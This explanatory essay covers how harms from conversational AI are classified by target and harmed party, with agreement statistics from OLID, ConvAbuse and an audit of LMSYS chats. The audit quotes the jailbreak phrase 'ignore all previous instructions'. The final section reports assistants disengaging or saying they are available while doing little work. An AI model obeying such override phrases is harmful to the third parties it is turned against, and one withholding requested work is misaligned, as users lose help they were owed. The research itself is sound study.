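# Classifying conversational AI harms by who is harmed

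## Targets, harmed parties and how agreement is measured

Conversational AI systems, which talk with people in ordinary language, include general assistants such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and companion apps whose characters play a friend or a partner. They can do harm, for example by giving a user dangerous medical advice, helping someone write threats to a neighbour, or repeating a slur against an ethnic minority. People also abuse these systems, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that safety research has paid less attention to this abuse than to harmful output.

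Researchers, companies and regulators track harms from conversational AI with harm taxonomies, which are sets of named categories used for labelling, testing or policy. Most taxonomies sort harms by subject matter, such as hate, self-harm, privacy or fraud. A taxonomy can also sort them by who is harmed: the user, another individual, or a group or society at large. A fourth category, the character that the assistant presents, is contested.

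The main purpose of a taxonomy is to ensure that people mean the same thing by the same word. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, gathered 1,725 risks from 74 existing lists and found that the lists used terms inconsistently. One list used "privacy" to mean that a model might leak personal details from its training data, while another used it to mean freedom from government surveillance. A company guarding against leaks and a regulator worried about surveillance could both report that they had addressed privacy.

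Slattery and colleagues sort harms by content, with seven domains that run from discrimination to the failures of AI systems themselves. They also sort by cause, which covers whether a human or an AI system brought the harm about, whether it was intentional, and whether it occurred before or after release. Harms can also be sorted by severity. In *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) had annotators rate each remark on a five-point scale that ends at overt incitement to hatred or violence.

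The harmed party is a fourth axis, and people have often skipped it. Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang (2024), in *Not My Voice!*, reviewed earlier AI taxonomies for a study of synthetic speech. They concluded that these helped to classify what harm an incident had inflicted but did not consider who had suffered it or who was answerable for it. One might hope to read the harmed party off the content. The incident counts in *AI Harmonics* (2025) suggest otherwise. Among physical harms, 22 incidents fell on vulnerable groups and 14 on users; among harms to autonomy, users led with 29 and artists and other content creators followed with 15. To know that a harm was physical is not yet to know whose body it was. (The rows are not perfectly clean either, since a distressed teenager talking to a chatbot is plausibly both a user and a member of a vulnerable group.)

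### The target and the harmed party

The target of an utterance or act is the person, group or thing it is aimed at. The harmed party is whoever suffers from it, whether or not they were the target. People easily confuse the two because in an ordinary quarrel they are the same person, but they can be different when one party to the conversation is a machine.

In 2017 journalists reported that Siri, Alexa and other voice assistants answered insults and sexual demands coyly, and after a public outcry the companies made the replies firmer. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, question whether the insults were a problem. They take it as obvious that an insult does not hurt the assistant, so in their view it matters only if it hurts somebody else or if the user goes on to treat people the same way.

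Whether swearing at a female-voiced assistant hurts somebody else depends on who is in the room. A man who does it alone has no audience. If others are present, Lima and Morisseau argue, they will presumably take the remark as referring to real women and hear it either as normal behaviour or as a joke for the company, though they may not know which. The target is the same whether or not he is alone, but the harmed parties differ. Lima and Morisseau also argue that the assistant's reply matters, because a meek answer chosen by a developer can make the abuse seem normal.

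Lima and Morisseau find little evidence that abuse of chatbots and robots carries over to real people. One study they discuss found that people abused an early chatbot called Jabberwacky more often and more aggressively than people abuse each other in conversation, and concluded that users knew their words were harmless. Another found that people who abused robots were also more abusive on Twitter, but attributed this to antisocial individuals rather than to any effect of the robots.

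Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) provide more direct evidence in *How Human is AI?*, a later experiment in which American supervisors worked on two tasks with ChatGPT while praising it, blaming it, showing anger or staying neutral. Each then wrote an email, without AI help, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten a safety-relevant test. The emails of those who had blamed ChatGPT scored 2.08 for hostility, against 1.21 for those who had praised it. If that holds outside the laboratory, an insult to a chatbot could harm a colleague who never saw it. The support is thin, though, because the participants were acting on instructions and writing to an imaginary person. The reported gap is also between blame and praise, not between blame and a neutral tone, so it may be due as much to praise reducing hostility as to blame increasing it.

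People can also be harmed by an exchange they took no part in. Hutiri and colleagues describe swatting, in which an anonymous caller uses a synthetic voice to report a bogus bomb threat and so sends armed police to a school or a private home. Only the police hear the voice and are deceived by it, but the people in the building may be injured, and taxpayers temporarily lose a police service. A record of who was spoken to would list the police and omit everyone else who was harmed.

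### Where target labels come from

The practice of labelling targets comes from research on social media abuse that predates today's chatbots. By 2017, several teams had built datasets whose labels contradicted one another, with one team labelling as hate speech what another labelled merely offensive. In *Understanding Abuse*, Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017) proposed reducing these differences to two questions: whether the abuse is directed at a specific individual or entity or generalised to a whole category of people, and whether it is explicit or depends on sarcasm, euphemism or context.

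Abuse can be directed or generalised, and explicit or implicit, which gives four categories. A slur thrown at a named user is directed and explicit. A mocking question to a man about which beauty salon he visited is directed and implicit. A call to kill the members of a religion is generalised and explicit, and a remark that "they" are good at mowing lawns is generalised and implicit. Waseem and colleagues expected annotators to agree more often on directed abuse, because they can picture the victim and judge the words from that person's position. Victims of directed abuse may also be more likely to report it, which would make platforms more likely to act.

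That second expectation depends on the target being able to see the content, which is usually possible with a nasty social media post but not with a private chat. When someone drafts a nasty message with an assistant's help, the target learns of it only when it arrives, if at all.

*Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019) presents a labelling scheme based on targets and applies it to 14,100 English tweets, which make up the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID). Annotators work through three levels of questions and stop when one no longer applies.

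| Level | Question | Labels and number of tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A | Is the tweet offensive? | Offensive (OFF) 4,640; not offensive (NOT) 9,460 |
| B | If offensive, does it insult or threaten a target? | Targeted (TIN) 4,089; untargeted swearing (UNT) 551 |
| C | If targeted, what is the target? | Individual (IND) 2,507; group (GRP) 1,152; other (OTH) 430 |

"Other" is a leftover category that covers organisations, situations, events and issues. Zampieri and colleagues trained two neural networks that scored zero on it and a simpler model that scored barely higher. They attributed the low scores to the small number of examples and the category's mix of unlike things. These were 2019 models, but the mix is a fault of the label and would make it hard for human annotators to apply too.

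The scheme spread quickly. *SemEval-2019 Task 6* (2019) reports that about 800 teams signed up for a contest built on it and 115 submitted results. *SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020) kept the same three levels for a multilingual sequel. But the scheme did not become a standard, and *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (2025) still reports no consensus on which categories and dimensions to use.

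OLID was not designed for chatbots and has no obvious target category for them. Its "individual" target may be an unnamed participant in the conversation, which in a chat could mean the user or the assistant. Cercas Curry and colleagues dealt with this by splitting individual targets into the system and third parties when they adapted the 2017 typology.

### Four harmed parties in one conversation

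Classifying harms by who is harmed requires four terms. The user is the person talking to the assistant. A third party is an identifiable individual or organisation that is harmed without taking part in the conversation. A group is people who share an identity or community and are harmed as members of it, and harm to society is the broadest form of group harm. The assistant persona is the character an AI system presents, including its name, voice and manner, as distinct from the model that produces it.

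In an invented conversation, a woman asks an assistant to write a message humiliating her former partner. The assistant writes one that includes a slur for his ethnic group. She reads it, starts to talk about the break-up, and says that she has not slept for days and sees no point in going on. The assistant offers a stock phrase of sympathy. She calls the assistant a worthless piece of junk and closes the window.

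| What happened | Target | OLID label | Harmed party |
|---|---|---|---|
| The humiliating message | The former partner | Individual | Third party |
| The slur in the draft | The former partner, by way of his ethnic group | Individual or group | Group |
| The user's despair | Nobody | Not offensive | User |
| The parting insult | The assistant | Unclear | Assistant persona, if anyone |

This one conversation receives four labels. The target and the harmed party are plainly the same only in the first row, and even there the harm depends on her pressing "send". The slur is aimed at one man but demeans everyone it refers to. The sentence expressing despair is the most urgent part of the conversation, but a scheme that looks for targets of offensive language misses it, because the annotator marks it "not offensive" at level A and doesn't label a target.

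In the last row, the assistant is certainly the target, but whether it is also a harmed party is doubtful. Existing schemes mostly exclude AI systems as harmed parties or do not address the question. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, coded thousands of AI incidents by the living entity harmed, and their rules excluded inanimate objects, including AI systems. Slattery and colleagues found that 3% of the frameworks they collected included the welfare of AI systems. It seems safest to read "assistant persona" as a label for the target of the abuse, and to require a separate argument for any claim that the system was harmed.

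Allmendinger and colleagues also had their coders pick one type of subject per incident, whoever was most directly harmed. This is sensible for counting because it includes each incident only once in a total. Coders applying this rule to the woman's conversation would keep one row of the table and drop the rest, and two careful coders could easily choose different rows.

### Measuring agreement

We can measure whether two coders keep the same row. The obvious measure, the share of cases on which they agree, overstates their reliability because it includes agreement by chance. Two people who answered a yes-or-no question by tossing coins would agree about half the time.

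Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two labellers:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed share of agreement and P_e is the share to expect by chance, given how often each labeller uses each category. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Both coefficients equal 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

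Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each judge ten items. If the items were conversations and the question were whether a third party suffered harm, Meg would answer yes twice and Owen four times. They both say yes to one conversation and no to five, so they agree on six out of ten, and the observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.4. Their 20 answers include 6 yeses and 14 noes. The chance that two of those answers drawn at random differ is (2 × 6 × 14) / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.4/0.442, or about 0.095.

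Kappa gives nearly the same result. Meg says yes 20% of the time and Owen 40%, so by chance they would both say yes in 8% of cases and both say no in 48%. Chance agreement (P_e) is therefore 0.56. Their actual agreement of 60% is only slightly higher, so kappa is 0.04/0.44, or 0.09.

Correcting for chance agreement matters when assessing the claim that directed abuse is easier to label. Waseem and colleagues support the claim by comparing 93% agreement on cyberbullying with kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 on harassment, offensive language and hate speech, but percentage agreement and kappa are different scales. If two annotators each mark a tenth of posts as bullying, they would agree on 82% of posts by chance, and 93% agreement would equal a kappa of 0.61. If they each mark half, the same 93% would equal a kappa of 0.86. These figures therefore cannot establish that directed abuse is easier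 to label, though the claim may well be right.

The same arithmetic explains the warning in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa is highly sensitive to how common a category is and that its values cannot be reliably compared across studies. Alpha also depends on how often labellers use each category, but it is more flexible. Krippendorff shows that it works with any number of labellers and with missing answers, and that it can count small disagreements on a severity scale less heavily than large ones.

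Scales for interpreting agreement coefficients differ. *Inter-rater reliability assessment for the new-born screening quality assurance* uses cut-offs it attributes to Krippendorff, which rate agreement as good above 0.80, low from 0.67 to 0.80, and really low below 0.67. A popular scale for kappa, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, rates anything from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". A coefficient of 0.65 could therefore be rated really low or substantial, so it is better to look at the number than the label.

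*Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that kappa in its usual form requires mutually exclusive categories. Conversations like the invented one don't meet this requirement, because all four labels are correct at once. The simplest fix is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question with its own coefficient. This can show that a scheme is reliable for users but very unreliable for groups, a difference that a single pooled figure would hide.

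### Three questions for any scheme

A scheme that sorts harms by harmed party must first be reliable, meaning that independent labellers, human or machine, give the same answer. Early results for incident reports are decent. The two language models that coded incidents for Allmendinger and colleagues reached kappas of 0.76 to 0.83 on who was harmed, somewhat below the 0.88 to 0.90 they reached on the kind of risk. Those models had news articles describing what happened, whereas a labeller with only a chat log has to guess whether a message drafted in the chat was ever sent.

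The labels should also point to a mitigation, meaning a measure that prevents or reduces the harm. They seem to do so in the invented conversation. Refusing the draft would have protected the former partner, a model that does not write slurs would have spared his ethnic group, and the user needed a referral to a crisis service. It is less clear that the assistant needed anything. But a refusal might also have deepened the user's distress, and a label for one harmed party does not show what harm might come from protecting another.

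Standard hazard lists are organised by content and have no field for the harmed party, so they can omit one without anyone noticing. Sorting by harmed party adds that field, but labellers can fill it only with people the record mentions, and a system's logs will not include people it never serves. Hutiri and colleagues count people whom speech generators exclude among those affected, for instance when the systems erase their way of speaking.

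## ConvAbuse: labelling whom users insult

In 2021 Cercas Curry and colleagues released ConvAbuse, the first public dataset to label the target of abuse in conversations between people and machines. They wanted to help designers whose systems have to respond to abusive users. Most systems at the time looked for keywords, so they flagged people who swore out of frustration and missed abuse that contained no swearing.

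Some of the raw conversations were already public. Fišer and Erjavec (2018), in *Chatbot abuse*, described five years of publicly searchable logs from an online chatbot and found that 46 of the 100 most distinctive words were swear words or insults. But they studied only vocabulary, so their results show that users often typed "idiot" but not whom they meant.

### Three systems and a sample

ConvAbuse combines logs from three very different chatbots. ELIZA, whose design dates from 1966, imitates a psychotherapist by turning the user's statements into questions. Fišer and Erjavec's logs of ELIZA come from a Slovenian research institute's website and cover 2002 to 2007. In 2019 and 2020, CarbonBot tried to persuade Facebook Messenger users to buy carbon offsets for their flights. In 2017 and 2018, Alana v2, a social chatbot competing in a contest run by Amazon, chatted with Alexa users in a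 female-sounding voice. The researchers had only automatic transcripts of what those users said.

| System | Examples | Ratings | Ratings marked abusive | Agreement on target (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alana v2 | 2,652 | 7,942 | 27.2% | 0.58 |
| CarbonBot | 1,515 | 4,650 | 6.7% | 0.43 |
| ELIZA | 2,670 | 8,118 | 21.2% | 0.70 |
| All | 6,837 | 20,710 | 20.4% | 0.61 |

The percentages of abuse for the three systems are not comparable. CarbonBot had so few conversations that the researchers labelled all of them, so 6.7% is its actual rate of abuse. For the other two systems, they used a sampling method designed to find abuse. They took 265 profanity patterns from Amazon and 1,532 terms from Hatebase, a crowd-sourced list of hate speech. They sorted conversations into six bands by the share of sentences containing a listed term, from none to a quarter, and drew utterances at random from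 each band. Including conversations with no listed terms gave them a chance of catching abuse that uses no bad words.

The public corpus is smaller than the one described in the table because Cercas Curry and colleagues withheld the Alana v2 conversations for privacy reasons. It contains 4,185 examples from the two text chatbots.

### The labelling scheme

Eight gender studies students in their early twenties labelled the examples. Each example was a single user utterance, shown with the system's turn just before it and one earlier turn from each side. At least three students rated each example, and the researchers kept every rating as well as the majority label.

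The students first rated severity. A score of +1 meant not abusive, 0 meant unclear, −1 meant rude but "still conversational", −2 meant insults and aggression, and −3 meant overt incitement to hatred, violence or discrimination.

If a remark was abusive, the annotators then chose whether its target was a group, the system, or an individual third party. Next, they labelled the abuse as explicit ("I think you're an idiot") or implicit ("but i think you should quit your job"). Both the target and directness categories come from Waseem and colleagues' typology. Finally, the annotators gave the remark one or more of eight type labels: general, sexist, sexual harassment, homophobic, racist, transphobic, ableist and intellectual (an attack on intelligence).

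The researchers revised the guidelines over three rounds of 100 examples each. When agreement was low, they asked the students to discuss the examples but did not require a consensus, because they saw abuse as partly a matter of perspective.

### How far the students agreed

The table shows how often different students agreed with each other. It also shows how often each student agreed with their own earlier answers, based on the tenth of the data that the students labelled twice.

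| Question | Between students (alpha) | Same student, second time (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive or not | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Severity | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| Target | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Directness | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| Type | 0.79 | 0.89 |

On these figures, the students labelled the type of abuse more consistently than its target, but agreement varied widely between types. It was 0.96 for racism and 0.84 for sexual harassment, but only 0.63 for sexism, partly because some students thought all sexual harassment was sexist and others did not. Agreement was zero for transphobia, which had only eight examples.

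Carelessness does not seem to explain the disagreement over targets. A student who labelled the same remark twice usually chose the same target both times, so each had a fairly settled reading and the readings differed. (They may have remembered some of their first answers, which would flatter the second column.)

Some remarks can be read in two ways. When CarbonBot sent one user a stock line about not putting up with abuse, the user replied "Bernie madoff son of a bitch". This may be an insult to Madoff, the financier who ran a famous fraud, or an accusation that a bot selling carbon offsets is also a fraud. Another user made a crude remark about CarbonBot's mother, and one student recorded the target as an individual third party, which fits the grammar of the sentence even though the mother does not exist. Such cases may help to explain why agreement on targets was lowest for CarbonBot,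 at 0.43, though that figure is unreliable because it is based on only about 310 abusive ratings.

Directness was even harder to label. Some students may have read "are you stupid" as implicit because it is phrased as a question, and they did not always agree on whether "wtf" was abuse.

The agreement figure for severity is uncertain. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) calculated an alpha of 0.72 from 2,225 ConvAbuse examples with at least three ratings each, compared with 0.46 in the original analysis. They do not discuss the difference. The missing Alana v2 data cannot explain it, because the original analysis found alphas of only 0.42 for ELIZA and 0.44 for CarbonBot. The selection of examples may contribute, as may how heavily each analysis counted a disagreement between, say, +1 and −2.

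### What an alpha of 0.61 means when one answer dominates

The system was the target of 92% of the abuse. When one label is this common, raters can agree nearly all the time and still get a moderate alpha.

Suppose that there were only two possible targets, the system and everybody else, and that 92% of labels went to the system and 8% to everybody else. Two labels drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.147. This is the expected disagreement, D_e, in the large-sample form that Omar and colleagues use. Since alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e, an alpha of 0.61 gives an observed disagreement of

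D_o = (1 − 0.61) × 0.147 ≈ 0.057

So the raters would agree about 94% of the time.

Raters disagree proportionally more often about the rare targets. For every 1,000 pairs of labels, 1,840 of the 2,000 labels are "system" and 160 are "somebody else". About 57 of the pairs contain one label of each kind. So if one rater says that the user is insulting the system, a second rater will agree 97% of the time, but if the first says that the user is insulting somebody else, the second will agree only 64% of the time.

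This simplifies the real task, which had three targets and more than two raters per example, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But the gap between raw agreement and alpha also appears in the real labels. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) reused the public part of ConvAbuse and reported that in 86% of cases, raters agreed unanimously on whether a remark was abusive. The alphas for the same question were 0.64 on ELIZA and 0.66 on CarbonBot. *STABLEVAL* (2026) describes ConvAbuse as a high-agreement dataset because pairs of raters agreed 84.4% of the time. That description is fair for ranking chatbots by how much abuse they attract, but the 64% is a concern for anyone trying to find the third parties whom users attack.

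### Whom users insulted

Users mostly insulted the system, which is unsurprising because nobody else was in the conversation. Sampling with Hatebase terms should, if anything, have found more attacks on groups than random sampling would.

Cercas Curry and colleagues compare this with Twitter. In OLID, the collection of offensive tweets, they find that about 47% of abusive posts targeted the person addressed, 36% attacked third-party groups and 16% attacked third-party individuals. OLID has no label for the person addressed, so this split depends on how they matched its categories to their own. OLID's published labels put 28% of targeted tweets in the group category, not 36%. Even so, the contrast with 92% is so large that a different matching would not remove it.

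Unlike other types of abuse in ConvAbuse, racism was mostly aimed at third parties. It made up under 5% of abusive examples, but it was severe. The students gave the mildest abusive score to only 7% of racist remarks, compared with 53% of attacks on intelligence. The 8% of abuse aimed at people therefore included some of the worst material in the corpus, and target labels are least dependable for that 8%.

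Software did badly on the same part. Cercas Curry and colleagues trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on their labels and scored it by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both misses and false alarms. BERT scored 89 at detecting whether a remark was abusive, compared with 55 for a keyword filter. When they trained it on OLID's tweets instead, it scored 38, worse than the keyword filter.

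BERT scored 33 on identifying targets, averaged over the three targets. A program that always answered "the system" would score about 32 if 92% of the test cases had that label, so BERT had probably learned little more than which answer was most common. It had few examples of the other two targets to learn from, since they made up only 8% of the abusive ratings, or about 340.

Models have since become much better at rating severity. Omar and colleagues replaced one of three human ratings with a model's and checked whether agreement fell. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreement went from 0.72 to 0.73, so the model agreed with the other raters about as well as another student would have. Some small open models lowered agreement to between 0.4 and 0.6. Omar and colleagues did not test the target labels, so their result does not show whether current models can identify the rare cases where the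 target is a third party.

The target of an insult affects what an assistant should do next. If a user insults the assistant, it has to choose whether to object, carry on or withdraw. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, found that current assistants differ widely in this choice. If a user makes a racist remark about a neighbour, the assistant's first job is to avoid joining in. A detector that reports only "abusive" cannot distinguish these cases, yet later work has often kept only that label. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) notes that earlier studies reduced the severity scale to abusive or not abusive, and the contest that Leonardelli and colleagues organised kept the target only as extra information.

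### Sexualised abuse

Sexual harassment accounted for about 40% of the abuse and sexism for 19%, followed by attacks on intelligence at 12%. Alana v2 received significantly more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than either of the other systems, which received more general insults and attacks on intelligence.

Cercas Curry and colleagues link the differences in sexualised abuse between the systems to gender. Alana v2 had a female name and voice, ELIZA had only a female-sounding name, and CarbonBot had neither. Because ELIZA attracted less sexualised abuse than Alana v2, they suggest that a name alone may not be enough to evoke a strong stereotype. An earlier study also found that female chatbots receive more sexualised abuse than male ones.

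The voice may well matter, but comparing three systems cannot establish that. Alana v2 also differed from ELIZA because it was a spoken system, made small talk instead of playing therapist, and was used more than a decade later. ELIZA's limits may have led to a different kind of insult. Fišer and Erjavec attribute how quickly users turned aggressive to its stupidity, and users can call a program stupid without drawing on a gender stereotype. A fair test would give the same chatbot different voices and randomly assign users to them.

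### Eight similar raters

The students were 19 to 21 years old. Nearly all were British, and all but one were white. Six were women and two were non-binary. Cercas Curry and colleagues chose them partly because they had studied the subject and belonged to groups that such abuse typically targets. They also matched the personas that users abused, since two of the three systems presented as female.

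But agreement among eight similar people does not show that others would agree with them. The 0.96 for racism means that a mostly white group nearly always gave the same answer, and they could still have missed remarks that people of other backgrounds would call racist. In another of the contest's datasets, for example, three Muslim immigrants to Britain and three other people labelled tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Whenever the two groups completely disagreed, the Muslim raters saw hate and the others did not.

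Adding more raters does not reveal failures within particular groups if the analysis pools everyone's answers. Omar and colleagues also tested models on DICES-350, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. When the researchers pooled all the ratings, four models were acceptable substitutes for a human rater. When they required a model to pass separately in each of 13 demographic groups, only one did. The other three all failed among Latinx raters, though the failures were narrow.

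The students also had to guess who was speaking, which matters because the same word can be an insult from one speaker and not from another. They told the researchers that they generally pictured a white, heterosexual man unless the conversation suggested otherwise. ELIZA's logs did not identify users, and conversations overlapped, so the earlier turn that a student read as context may sometimes have come from a different person.

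### Harms with no label

ConvAbuse labels only what users said. The system's replies appear as context, with no label for any harm they do. In one exchange, ELIZA asked a user, "How long have you been on the verge of suicide?" The user answered that it had been since the age of ten, and the program asked why the user had brought up being ten years old. A student correctly marked the user's next remark "not abusive" and left every other field empty. This scope is reasonable for a corpus about abusive users, but it leaves the same gap that OLID's labels did for the woman who had not slept for days.

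The scheme also has no field for who is harmed when the target is a machine. Cercas Curry and colleagues object that abuse of chatbots imitates the misogyny and harassment that women suffer, and that submissive replies from female personas reinforce sexist stereotypes. They do not argue that insulting a chatbot is wrong in itself. On that view, the abuse harms women as a group. Yet a student following the scheme would label a sexual demand to Alana v2 as aimed at an individual (the system) and keep "group" for remarks that attack a group outright. The type label "sexist" captures part of this harm, but it describes only the content of the remark. The transcripts also do not record who else was in the room.

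## Hostility toward the assistant in 777,453 conversations, and whom it harms

ConvAbuse had only 6,837 examples, so eight students could label the target of every abusive remark. Larger collections need automatic detectors, which may identify what a message contains but not whom it is aimed at. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (September 2026), Fanqi Zeng, Sadid Hasan and Chaocheng He ran two detectors on the same conversations and found that the detectors mostly flagged different messages.

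The conversations come from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats from April to August 2023. People held them on two websites, a demonstration of the Vicuna model and Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare chatbots. The audit covers the 777,453 chats in English, which contain about 1.5 million user messages. The 25 models include GPT-4 and the first Claude, but also small open models with little safety training.

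### Two detectors that barely agree

One detector is a lexicon, a list of text patterns the researchers wrote to catch hostility toward the assistant. Four of its eight categories cover profanity, insults, threats and hate. The other four cover pressure: jailbreaks (attempts to override a model's rules, such as "ignore all previous instructions"), aggressive demands, false claims of authority, and attempts to extract sexual content.

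The other detector is OpenAI's moderation filter, whose labels came with the dataset. It sorts messages by content category, such as harassment, hate, violence or self-harm. Zeng and colleagues used its harassment and hate flags as the closest match to hostility. But the filter rates how toxic a message is, whether or not the message is aimed at the assistant.

The two detectors agreed on 97.21% of user turns, but each flagged so few turns that random flagging at the same rates would produce 96.83% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.9721 − 0.9683) / (1 − 0.9683), or 0.12. The detectors are still weakly related, since they flagged 3,240 of the same turns and random flagging would produce an overlap of about 350.

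Zeng and colleagues had a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read samples of the flagged turns and judge which were real mistreatment of the assistant.

| Flagged by | Turns | Share judged real | Estimated real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexicon only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,260 |
| Filter only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,070 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,130 |
| Either | 44,999 | 29.9% | 13,470 |

The estimated 13,470 cases amount to 0.90% of user turns, compared with 3.00% before the correction.

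Of the 223 turns that only the filter flagged, 18 (8.1%) were aimed at the assistant. In most of the rest, the user asked the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist story. One common template was an instruction to speak as a member of some group and say something offensive. The lexicon has no pattern for such requests because they do not insult the assistant. The filter misses most jailbreaks because phrases like "ignore all previous instructions" contain nothing toxic.

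In ConvAbuse, by contrast, the system was the target of 92% of the abuse. The two figures measure different things, since the students labelled abusive remarks and the filter also flags requests. The technology had also changed. Nobody would have asked ELIZA for a racist joke, because it could not have written one, but a language model can, and the joke harms the group it mocks.

A content filter is therefore a poor way to detect abuse of the assistant. If a company warned users for abusing its assistant whenever the filter flagged harassment or hate, about seven in eight warnings would go to people who hadn't abused it. Many of those people may well need a response, but it should be a refusal that protects the person or group they wanted to attack.

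### What the 0.90% contains

Even the corrected figure consists mostly of real jailbreaks, at about 0.35% of user turns, and sexual coercion, at 0.32%, rather than abuse in the everyday sense. Profanity, insults and threats together account for about 0.13%, or one turn in 800, when the lexicon's raw counts are multiplied by the share judged real.

A jailbreak targets the assistant, but the user usually wants something from the model and isn't hostile toward it. Whether anyone is harmed depends on what the model then writes. Someone who extracts instructions for stalking a former partner has targeted the assistant but endangered the partner. Classifying by target would group this with insults such as "you're useless", though the harms have almost nothing in common.

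The rates also come from an unusual group of users. Visitors to Chatbot Arena came to test models, and many pasted in ready-made jailbreaks, so the 6,403 jailbreak flags cover only 2,199 distinct texts. People who use an assistant for work or companionship may behave very differently.

The judge is another weak point. It classified each message without the surrounding conversation, so it could not tell a quarrel from a running joke. One of the researchers relabelled 107 items without seeing the judge's answers and agreed with it on 83% to 100%, depending on the task. But profanity was the only lexicon category in that check, so nobody checked the judge on jailbreaks or sexual coercion, which make up most of the 0.90%.

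The largest uncertainty is recall, the share of real cases that the detectors find. A researcher read 29 turns that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment (13.8%), all involving pressure for content or role-play rather than insults. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the whole dataset, and it came from only one part of it. But if that rate held throughout, the detectors would have missed more than ten times as many cases as they found. The 0.90% figure is therefore best read as the rate of mistreatment that these two detectors can find.

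### Apologies and what follows them

Zeng and colleagues also looked for assistant behaviour that precedes hostility, using 721,020 pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message. The lexicon flagged 3.16% of messages that followed an apology and 1.66% of those that followed other replies.

They report the association as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds of hostility were 0.0316/0.9684 after an apology and 0.0166/0.9834 otherwise, a ratio of about 1.9. After adjustment for refusals, reply length, position in the conversation and similar factors, the ratio was 1.56. With the moderation filter's flags as the measure of hostility, it was 2.19.

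Comparing whole models gives the opposite result. Across 24 models, those that apologised more received less hostility after their replies, with a correlation of −0.47. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.)

A model that apologises more can get less hostility overall, even if users turn hostile more often after apologies than after ordinary replies. For example, users might turn hostile after 1% of a polished model's ordinary replies and 1.5% of its apologies, compared with 4% and 6% for a crude model. If the polished model apologises in 15% of its replies and the crude one in 5%, their overall rates of hostility are about 1.1% and 4.1%.

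Neither result shows whether apologies cause hostility. Assistants apologise when something has gone wrong, so a user whose code has just failed for the third time is likely both to receive an apology and to swear. Much of the hostility also began before the apology, and adjusting for whether the user's previous message was hostile reduced the ratios to 1.25 and 1.64. Most of what the filter flags is not aimed at the assistant, so the filter-based ratio may partly reflect users repeating a request for toxic text after a refusal. Refusals do not seem to explain the whole association, though, since it persisted after excluding replies that pattern matching identified as refusals.

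The comparison between models is no firmer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that better-trained models apologise politely, attract calmer users and frustrate them less. Models certainly attracted different users, since the share of opening messages flagged as harassment, which users wrote before the model had replied, ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% between models, a much wider spread than after replies. But a model's apology rate barely correlated with hostility in opening messages (0.05), which counts against the idea that apologetic models attract calmer people. The idea that they frustrate users less fits better. To separate these explanations, a company would have to show randomly chosen users the same answer with and without an apology.

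About 57% of the genuine apologies came with a refusal or no real answer, so the researchers recommend treating an apology as a cue to improve the answer instead of apologising again. A better answer would help the user even if the apology had done no harm.

Jailbreaks and demands were most common in opening messages, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% in the second. In conversations with at least twelve user turns, profanity, insults, threats and hate rose from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth. Screening opening messages would therefore catch many prepared jailbreaks but would do little about hostility from users who lose patience later in the conversation.

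### When the abuse continues

The audit does not show how assistants should handle a user who remains hostile. Guey and colleagues tested how eight models available in July 2026 responded to continued hostility, using 448 scripted conversations with five user turns each. In 384 of them (48 per model), the user began with an ordinary request about coding, facts, planning or writing, then moved through frustration and insults to sustained abuse. Half the scripts were in English and half in Chinese. In the other 64 conversations, the user stayed frustrated but never made personal attacks.

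The study distinguished two ways of withdrawing. In hard disengagement, the assistant says unconditionally that it will not continue and offers no way to resume. In soft withdrawal, it steps back but leaves open the possibility of continuing. The study also recorded whether the assistant said it was still available and whether its reply did any work on a task. Three other language models labelled the replies by majority vote.

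| Model | Hard disengagement | Soft withdrawal | Said it was available | Did task-related work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 12 | 15 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 11 | 21 | 12 |
| Qwen3 Max | 13 | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 12 | 25 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31 | 48 | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 42 | 48 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 3 | 40 | 38 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0 | 14 | 48 | 44 |

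The numbers count replies to the fifth message, out of 48 for each model. The four models that never disengaged outright behaved very differently from one another. Grok 4.5 usually kept working. Claude Fable 5 always said it was available, but did some of the work in only seven replies. Someone who needs a bug fixed is not much better off with an assistant that says it is available but does no work than with one that disengages.

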